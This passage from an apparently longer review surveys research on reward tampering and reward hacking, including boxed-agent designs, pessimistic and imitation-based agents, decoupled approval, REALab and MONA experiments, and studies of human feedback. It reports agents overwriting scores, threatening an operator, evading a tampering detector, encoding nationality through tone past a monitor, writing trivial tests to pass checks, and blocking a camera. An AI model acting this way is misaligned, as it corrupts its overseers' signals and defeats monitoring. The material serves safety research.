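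The room must stop information from leaving during an episode. It must also keep the operator away from the hardware, because the agent could otherwise talk the operator into altering the computer. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the shells. The outer shell has a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues consider this risk much smaller than the risk a coal miner faces. The hardest problem is vibration in the solid support under the glass box. They suggest cancelling most of it and hiding the rest in random noise. They think a nation or a large company could easily afford the construction.

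The agent also has to believe that the outside world cannot affect its reward. It might instead conclude that its reward is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. The design discourages this belief by penalising the memory that the agent's world models use within an episode. Each model has a limited number of memory cells for computing what happens during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. Each extra cell multiplies the model's prior weight by a factor b < 1. At b = 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more cells.

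Cohen and colleagues prove that as b approaches 0, it becomes practically certain that the agent will eventually plan only with models that lack such effects. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model with these effects uses more memory than the true one. They checked this assumption against ten tasks on a public leaderboard, where successful agents tended to have larger networks in larger environments. This is weak evidence about models of the whole world, and they offer it mainly to show that the assumption can be tested. The theorem does not cover the agent's early behavior. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

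A human mentor, separate from the operator, sometimes takes over for an entire episode. This is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from it. If the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are among the possibilities the agent considers, its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it needs the mentor less and less.

The walls do not protect the operator from the agent's text. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. They also consider a convincing but wrong answer less dangerous than an attempt to gain power, because people can discover the fault and try again. In the next episode, for example, the operators could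 ask for the best argument against a new proposal, which the agent would have a strong incentive to provide. This works only if people find the fault before the proposal does irreversible harm.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that can plan far ahead but avoids plans that might turn out badly. At each step, it does the following:

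1. It ranks its models of the world by how probable they are, given everything it has observed, and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a fixed level β, such as 0.95.
2. It calculates the expected reward of each plan under every model it has kept, and values the plan by the lowest result.
3. It picks the plan with the highest such value.
4. It draws one world model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates what the mentor would earn. If this beats the value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if its own plan is worth 0, the mentor chooses the action.

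Suppose the repair agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its reward reflects the supervisor's satisfaction and a 10 per cent chance that it is the number in the score file. Honest work earns 0.7 per step in either case. The table shows the average reward per step over 1,000 steps.

| Plan | If reward reflects satisfaction | If reward is the number in the file | Weighted average | Worst case |
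|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Overwrite the file once, and continue only if it pays | 0.6993 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.6993 |
| Overwrite the file throughout | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

An ordinary agent acts on the weighted average of its models and tries overwriting the file. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 keeps both models and does the work, however long its horizon. But if it gave the file model a probability of 0.96, it would keep only that model and overwrite the file. More experience of honest work would not correct this, because both models predict the same rewards for honest work. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about wireheading, but say that it is informal and inconclusive.

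Their main safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true model of the world, and c × w is the prior weight of a "doomsday" model. The doomsday model matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before E therefore don't lower its weight relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the doomsday model among those it considers, and any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

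Designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognise it, as long as the agent's world models can check for it within their computing limits. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time at the start, which should raise the weight of the true model. The theorem also applies to beneficial events, so an agent cautious enough never to seize its reward may also never try a new medical treatment.

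Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward will eventually be at least as high as the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. These results assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and they don't bound how long this takes.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. An observer will eventually become 99 per cent sure that the choices are not random, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. If β is close enough to 1, the safety theorem implies that the mentor will usually make the choice that brings the observer to 99 per cent. So the agent can help cause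 an event that the mentor would almost never have caused alone. For the theorem to prevent a catastrophe, the mentor has to act safely even in situations the agent has created.

### Asking the demonstrator

An agent that only imitates has no reward to tamper with. It can still cause harm by imitating badly, because one mistake may lead to situations that the demonstrator never faced. Earlier theory dealt with this by assuming that the environment restarts, for example that a driving program gets a new car after every crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption and lets the imitator ask for help throughout its life.

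The imitator considers many models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. With the remaining probability, which is zero if the models agree completely, it asks the demonstrator. Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator will repair a file with probability 0.7 and leave it alone with probability 0.3, while another gives 0.5 to each. The imitator repairs the file with probability 0.5, leaves it alone with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

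Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations do not follow their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left.

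The main results depend on the true model staying among those the imitator keeps. If w is the true model's prior weight, the probability of this is at least 1 − α/w. The expected number of questions may be infinite, but they become rarer:

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

For the travel agency, where α was 10⁻¹⁴, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. The imitator learned far faster than this bound guarantees.

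Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control, its probability with the imitator in control is limited. The limit falls towards zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but only as a power of a logarithm. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the demonstrator's probability would have to be below about 1 in 10^7,300 for the limit to be informative, even for a single step. The guarantee is therefore most useful for actions the demonstrator would never take, because the imitator gives them a probability of exactly zero as long as it keeps the true model.

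Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer model is likely to match a real demonstrator exactly, and that they cannot say in general how to choose α. Imitation also limits performance, because the imitator comes to act like the demonstrator even where it could do better.

### An advisor who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that tries to earn as much reward as possible but can let an advisor act in its place at any step. The agent delegates to avoid traps, states that permanently reduce what it can earn. Suppose one of two buttons earns 1 at every step and the other ends all reward forever. An agent that does not know which is which cannot safely find out by trying them.

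The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have more than some minimum probability of choosing the best action. Someone acting at random would qualify if there were no traps and the minimum were low enough. From time to time, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and follows the best plan under it. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action, and if so, it lets the advisor act instead.

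This rule lets Kosoy bound how quickly the agent learns, whereas Cohen and Hutter prove only what happens eventually. The agent's total loss compared with the best possible policy is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(−3/4), where γ is the discount factor, and the number of delegated actions is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, these limits rise by factors of 1,000 and 10, so the limit on average loss per step falls to a tenth. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and designers have to tune the algorithm to its horizon in advance.

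Kosoy's theorem does not solve reward tampering by itself. A state where the agent has seized a high reward is not a trap, because traps are defined by lost reward. If tampering is the best way to earn reward, an advisor who would never do it does not meet the theorem's conditions. The agent may still avoid tampering because it delegates doubtful actions to the advisor, but the theorem's bound on its losses no longer applies.

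### A penalty for straying from an imitator

The penalty that keeps a chatbot near its earlier answers during reinforcement learning relies on a form of imitation, because those answers come from a base model that has learned to predict text, much of it written by people. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the standard objective as

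expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π departs from π₀. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that π gives. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/λ)

where R(y) is the reward for the answer. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer 0.1 per cent of the time, and this answer earns 1 while all others earn 0. Training raises its probability to about 0.3 per cent at λ = 1 and to 96 per cent at λ = 0.1. An answer that the base model never gives stays at zero.

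The penalty therefore works best when the base model completely rules out harmful behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model learned from human behaviour cannot do this in unfamiliar situations. A careful imitator with no examples of how people act in a situation should give some probability to many actions, including ones people would never take. For example, people may never take a certain action while their imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. An agent that takes the action with that same probability has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

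The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any such model, there is a variant that behaves identically until some new event happens and then follows a plan for earning nearly the maximum reward. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, it gets at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The training data cannot lower this ratio, because the event has not happened yet. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to the plan, while diverging from the imitator by roughly Δ bits in total. Δ is small when the event and the plan are simple to describe, and a plan can be as simple as "maximise the reward".

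This argument uses almost the same construction as the safety theorem for the pessimistic agent. That agent judges a plan by its worst case, so a doomsday model that nobody can yet rule out makes it more careful. An ordinary imitator instead averages over its models, so one improbable model is enough to let a learner kept close to the imitator follow a forbidden plan.

More human data helps very little. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A different measure of distance would not necessarily help either. If designers limit total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give the same event, the agent is more likely than the base policy to take an action only when that action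 maximises its expected reward. This holds even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the base model played the student. A separate program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Over the whole conversation, the agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The agent used most of the permitted divergence in the first few turns, after which the base model readily continued the simple pattern of silence. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies.

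GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared the transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time. An allowance of 10 nats is enough to adopt a behaviour that the base model would show only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would meet a student's remarks with repeated silence, so the agent had probably strayed further from human behaviour than from the model of it. The experiment shows an agent using its allowance to switch to a simple, unhelpful pattern, but not an agent seizing its reward. The theory would require the behaviour to be simple because it earns a high reward, and Cohen and colleagues note that silence was not simple for that reason.

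The proposed solution uses the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base policy. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the demonstrator. The new rule is "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes no acceptable action will be left, and the agent will have to ask for help.

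Quantilization, another of the five remedies in the 2022 paper, also depends on the base policy. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the actions that a base policy might take. Any action is then at most 100 times more likely than under the base policy, so quantilization is safe only if the base policy makes harmful actions rare enough.

### Computing power and performance

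Most of these algorithms need far too much computation to run. BoMAI, for example, would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, which finds the best move in a game by working through all the possibilities. Minimax came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero, and they argue that it often helps to solve a problem in theory first. Cohen and Hutter likewise expect any general advance in approximate reasoning to make pessimistic agents more practical.

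But an approximation may lose the property that makes a design safe. Several neural networks could approximate the leading models of a demonstrator, but if they all wrongly expect the demonstrator to accept some harmful action, taking the lowest of their probabilities will not help. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues considered it an open question how to build a practical version of their cautious imitator. They were reluctant to rely on a group of networks when a catastrophe was possible without a strong argument that the group covered every relevant possibility.

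Critics can also object that caution limits what an agent achieves. Cohen and Hutter tentatively reply that people often miss patterns that the evidence supports with 99 per cent confidence, and that a pessimistic agent could act on them. Their only proof that the agent can beat its mentor is the coin example. Cohen and colleagues (2024) expect their proposal to allow "decently superhuman" performance but not the best possible.

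A different kind of caution may be easier to train. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes teaching AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so they would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, such a system can be confident about how the world works and still avoid gambles. Forethought argues that people could then pay a misaligned system modest amounts not to rebel.

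Risk aversion would also make an agent less willing to gamble on seizing its reward. An agent that earns 0.7 per step by honest work and values a total reward by its square root would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above about 84 per cent, instead of 70 per cent. Risk aversion would do little to stop an agent that had found a safe way to tamper undetected.

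## Experiments in small simulated worlds

A proof about the best possible policy doesn't establish whether a learning algorithm will reach that policy. Simulations can settle this in small cases. The experimenter defines both the intended reward and the mechanism that can corrupt it, so the gap between intended and observed reward is easy to measure. They can also test a remedy in a world built to satisfy the remedy's assumptions.

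### When an agent can learn from corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when any learner could succeed. In their model, each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the number the agent observes:

observed reward = C_s(true reward)

In most states, C_s leaves the true reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s turns every true reward there into 1. The model also covers reward gaming, as when a boat-racing agent circles a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly and loses every race.

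If corruption can take any form, no agent can be sure of doing well. For every world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption also changes, so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent must then behave the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. Whether a robot stands in the shower or bakes cakes, it does badly if the reward it observes for that activity is false. Everitt and colleagues define regret as the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its world. They prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

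An agent can still choose badly when it knows that only a few states are corrupt. Suppose it can move freely among ten states and knows that at most two are corrupt. It treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward, and after exploring it settles on the state that looks best. In the worst case, this state is corrupt and has a true reward of 0.1, while the other corrupt state has a true reward of 1 but looks worse. The agent then loses 0.9 per step indefinitely, as much as an ordinary reward maximiser would. Further visits do not help, because each state always gives the same observed reward.

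The agent is stuck because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Feedback is decoupled if the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from a supervisor's description. In a simple case, there are two states, A and B, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary learner that observes 0 in A and 1 in B cannot tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can receive a report on both states while in A and another while in B. If both reports give 0 for A and 1 for B, they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent knows the true rewards.

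More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the correct reports outnumber the corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such feedback can reduce its average regret to zero. The proof requires that corruption depend on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. A faulty sensor may satisfy this condition, but a supervisor does not if they misjudge a certain kind of repair wherever the agent is.

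### Taking one action and asking about another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a training method for neural networks. The supervisor scores actions by approval, a judgement that already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent needs to maximise only the approval of its current action. An ordinary approval learner receives a score for the action it takes, so if that action interferes with the score, the learner never gets an uncorrupted score for it.

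In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy π. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to score the other, k. The score then changes the probability of k.

Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's approval of action k in state s. Suppose that the state s′ that follows a shifts every score by the same amount c(s′), whatever the agent asked about. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy in proportion to the score times ∇log π(k|s), the direction that makes k more likely. The average change is

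E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k|s)]

= E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The last term splits into two factors because s′ depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The second of these factors is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

E[∇log π(k|s)] = Σ π(k|s) × ∇π(k|s)/π(k|s) = ∇Σ π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0

The average update therefore depends only on the supervisor's true approval. In ordinary approval learning, k and a are the same action, so the term does not split and training favours whatever raises the scores. The shift cancels only on average. Each update still contains it, so a large shift makes learning noisier.

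Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The supervisor scores the good action 1 and the tampering action 0, but tampering adds 10 to the score the agent observes. If p is the probability that the agent tampers, the average observed scores are as follows.

| Learner and type of tampering | Good action | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval, when tampering raises every score | 1 + 10p | 10p |
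| Decoupled approval, when tampering raises only its own score | 1 | 10p |

When tampering raises every score, the good action stays ahead by 1 for any value of p. The method fails in the last row, where a "self-aggrandizing" action raises the score specifically for questions about that same action, as when a repair agent persuades its supervisor that overwriting scores is good practice. Tampering then scores higher than the good action once p exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if the agent rarely tries such actions, but they leave the proof to later work. Tampering that replaces every score with the same number is less dangerous because it gains no advantage over the good action, although it reduces the information in the scores and, if permanent, destroys it.

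The two actions must also be independent over the whole of training. This is harder to arrange with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. The policy changes as the agent learns, and in periods when the agent often tampers, it also often asks about tampering. Questions about tampering then coincide with inflated scores without causing them. The correction gives more weight to scores for actions the agent seldom asks about. In the two-action example, the corrected algorithm preferred the good action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected algorithm did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval learning never did.

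Uesato and colleagues then generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient learner earned more than 80 per cent of the supervisor's own return in every world, while the ordinary approval learner did so in 35 per cent of them.

### Rewards written in movable blocks

In those random worlds, a table specifies the corruption. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator in which corruption results from ordinary physics. The agent walks around in first-person view, collecting apples. A program records each score as the distance between two blocks in the same world, and the agent learns only from the distance it reads. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

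Uesato and colleagues tested their method on a task with small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking it ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small apples first. The experimenters recorded tampering if the observed score differed from the true score by more than 10 at any point in an episode.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
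|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

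The ordinary learner went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The learner with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks but still disturbed them by accident in 6 per cent of episodes. The best decoupled learner tampered with them no more often than that.

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, since approval of single actions alone brought the rate down to 18 per cent among the policy-gradient learners. These agents gathered apples until their route took them past a block, then picked it up or threw it. They never went out of their way to reach one, which is what theory predicts for agents with a short horizon. How much decoupling adds therefore depends on how often the normal route passes an opportunity to tamper. In another apple-collecting task, where the supervisor penalised tampering, every approval learner, with or without decoupling, tampered in at most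 3 per cent of episodes, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary learner.

The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward. The experiment therefore shows that decoupling preserves good advice, but not that people could supply such advice. People may also find it harder to judge an action the agent does not carry out, because they have to imagine its results.

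Penalising detected tampering is the most obvious remedy, but it failed. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, and it caught every case by an ordinary learner it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent, penalising it and ending the episode whenever the network detected tampering. The agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Decoupled approval does not need a detector, because the agent gains nothing from tampering that nobody notices.

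### Forecasts in place of later rewards

Decoupled approval deals with a single action that corrupts its own score. An agent can also prepare the ground in one step and collect the reward in another. *MONA*, whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses this second problem under the name of multi-step reward hacking, a term that covers both gaming and tampering. At each step, the agent maximises

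immediate reward + the supervisor's forecast of how much the action will help later

Rewards that arrive later do not count towards the current action. A plan can still take many steps, but only if the supervisor can see why each step is useful.

The experiments compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same scores at each step, but ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the second step's reward toward the first.

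In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The score for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA learner wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA learner had a lower observed score but did better on thorough tests the experimenters had held back. The experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they believe this affected how it explored.

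In the second setting, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary learner exceeded this limit, although a monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost none. The learner had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Its score fell sharply when the experimenters changed only the nationality. The MONA learner scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect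 it.

### The camera and the boxes

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can deliver both if it first pushes a box in front of the camera. The second box adds 1 to the reward and the extra steps subtract less than 0.5, so blocking the camera, when possible, always earns more over a whole episode.

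The experimenters computed the forecasts from a policy that delivers one box and stops. They varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. With a horizon of one step, the agent delivered a single box. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. Random errors in the forecasts made the agent less reliable at short horizons, but even with large errors, it performed well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera. When the experimenters removed the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

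A variant with four partly transparent boxes made the exploit harder, because the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could safely plan. Designers of a real system would have to guess how far ahead the agent could safely plan, since they would not know in advance how complicated the easiest exploit is.

These results came from an algorithm that calculates the best action for every position. The experimenters also trained neural networks by trial and error. In their released results, the ordinary learner blocked the camera and delivered both boxes in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA learner behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent and never exploited the camera. In another test, MONA training began with a network that always blocked the camera, and the network stopped doing so in about as many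 steps as a new network needed to learn the task. The method therefore keeps an agent from discovering the exploit and also removes the exploit's advantage for an agent that already knows it.

### What short-sighted training costs

The supervisor's forecast must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan setting, the experimenters tried scoring each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the "correct" decision. The exploit soon returned, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in its decision. *MONA* arranges the kinds of forecast on a scale. At the safe end, the supervisor asks whether an action would help a person finish the task. At the other end, the supervisor lets the agent finish and reports the result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

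Keeping outcomes out of the forecast limits what the agent can learn. If the forecasts are perfect, MONA finds the best possible policy, and if they reflect what an expert could achieve from each state, it does at least as well as the expert. But it will not learn a good strategy that the supervisor fails to recognise. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which expert players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. The researchers thought the systems of early 2025 did not need this restriction and recommended closer monitoring instead.

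Like other short-sighted learners, a MONA agent can still use an exploit that takes a single step. In the programming task, for instance, it could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent may also carry out a longer exploit if the preparatory steps score well on their own.

In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, the forecasts came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced them with predictions from simple models trained on examples of intended behaviour and of exploits. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails to deliver even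 one box has little opportunity to deliver two, so this result does not show that learned forecasts are safe. Heath also confirmed the original contrast between MONA and ordinary learning, using the released results rather than a full new training run.

### The limits of a built-in exploit

In all these experiments, the experimenters built the exploit and put it within the agent's reach. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents that started too far from the blocks never discovered what moving them did. The 78 per cent tampering rate therefore depends on the layout as well as the algorithm, and does not predict how often a deployed system would tamper.

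An exploit may also go unused for reasons unrelated to safety. The MONA paper describes another setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary learners to collude by taking turns to win at a very low price. The agents tried this, and some even used the size of their opening bids to signal how much they could afford, but they always went back to competing. The researchers attributed this to the training set-up. Because both methods led to the same behaviour, the comparison provided no evidence about MONA's effect.

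An agent in the simulated tasks can also do its work without understanding how it gets feedback. It can collect apples, for example, without knowing that the blocks affect that feedback. But a personal assistant has to predict how its user will react to be useful, and the same knowledge would help it influence the user's ratings. Kumar and colleagues therefore call their simulator a valid but incomplete test. If a method fails when tampering means moving a block, designers should be very wary of using it elsewhere, but a method that passes may still fail in the real world, where there are many more ways to tamper.

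The agents in these experiments also learned to tamper only after doing it by chance and receiving a higher score. The results are therefore weak evidence about the kind of agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, which would work out in advance that tampering was possible.

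## Studies of the people who teach and evaluate

In most of the simulated experiments, a program played the supervisor, and its scores were accurate until the agent interfered with them. Human supervisors can give wrong scores from the start because they misunderstand the algorithm they are teaching, overlook mistakes, or like some answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Training can exploit each of these errors.

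### How people give rewards

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback. The learning algorithm ignored which object a person clicked and applied every reward to the whole state of the kitchen. Seventeen participants succeeded, but people did not use rewards in the way the algorithm was built for.

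Standard reinforcement learning treats a reward as an evaluation of the current state or the last action, but many participants used it to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of them rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. The algorithm treated the hint as a reward for whatever Sophie had just done.

The algorithm also treats praise and punishment symmetrically, but on average 69.8 per cent of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie had learned much. Generous praise can create a loop that an agent will exploit. For example, a teacher might give 0.5 whenever the robot picks up the spoon, nothing when it puts the spoon down, and 1 for a finished cake. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.75, picking up the spoon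 at every second step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.75²), or about 1.14, which is more than the 1 for finishing the cake at once.

A third assumption is that the reward function stays the same while the agent learns. Participants gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they could see that their feedback was working. They also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed it made no difference.

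MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, but the dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round it always behaved passably. People scored each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). On average, they gave the first step of the third round 9.8 if their dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

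The reward for the same action in the same state therefore varied. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does. If a bad route is worth 2, a passable one 6 and the best one 10, the passable route has an advantage of 4 for a dog that usually takes the bad route and −4 for a dog that usually takes the best.

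An agent that tries to maximise the sum of the scores people give it could gain by sometimes misbehaving, if people praise its recovery more than they punish the lapse. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses each score directly to make recent actions more or less likely, without predicting later scores. They used it to teach a small mobile robot five behaviours.

### The hand in front of the camera

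Asking people for comparisons instead of scores avoids some of these problems. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes a method in which a person compares short clips of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's post about the same research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

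Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved the problem. The result looks like input tampering, because the hand's position misled the supervisor about the state of the world. But nothing suggests that the robot planned to deceive anyone; training favoured whatever looked like a grasp on the screen.

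The researchers could correct this error because they noticed it. If a task has no reward function apart from people's preferences, Christiano and colleagues can only judge by eye how well the agent has satisfied those preferences. Measuring how often people are fooled requires tasks with known answers.

### Approval of wrong answers before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program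 worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

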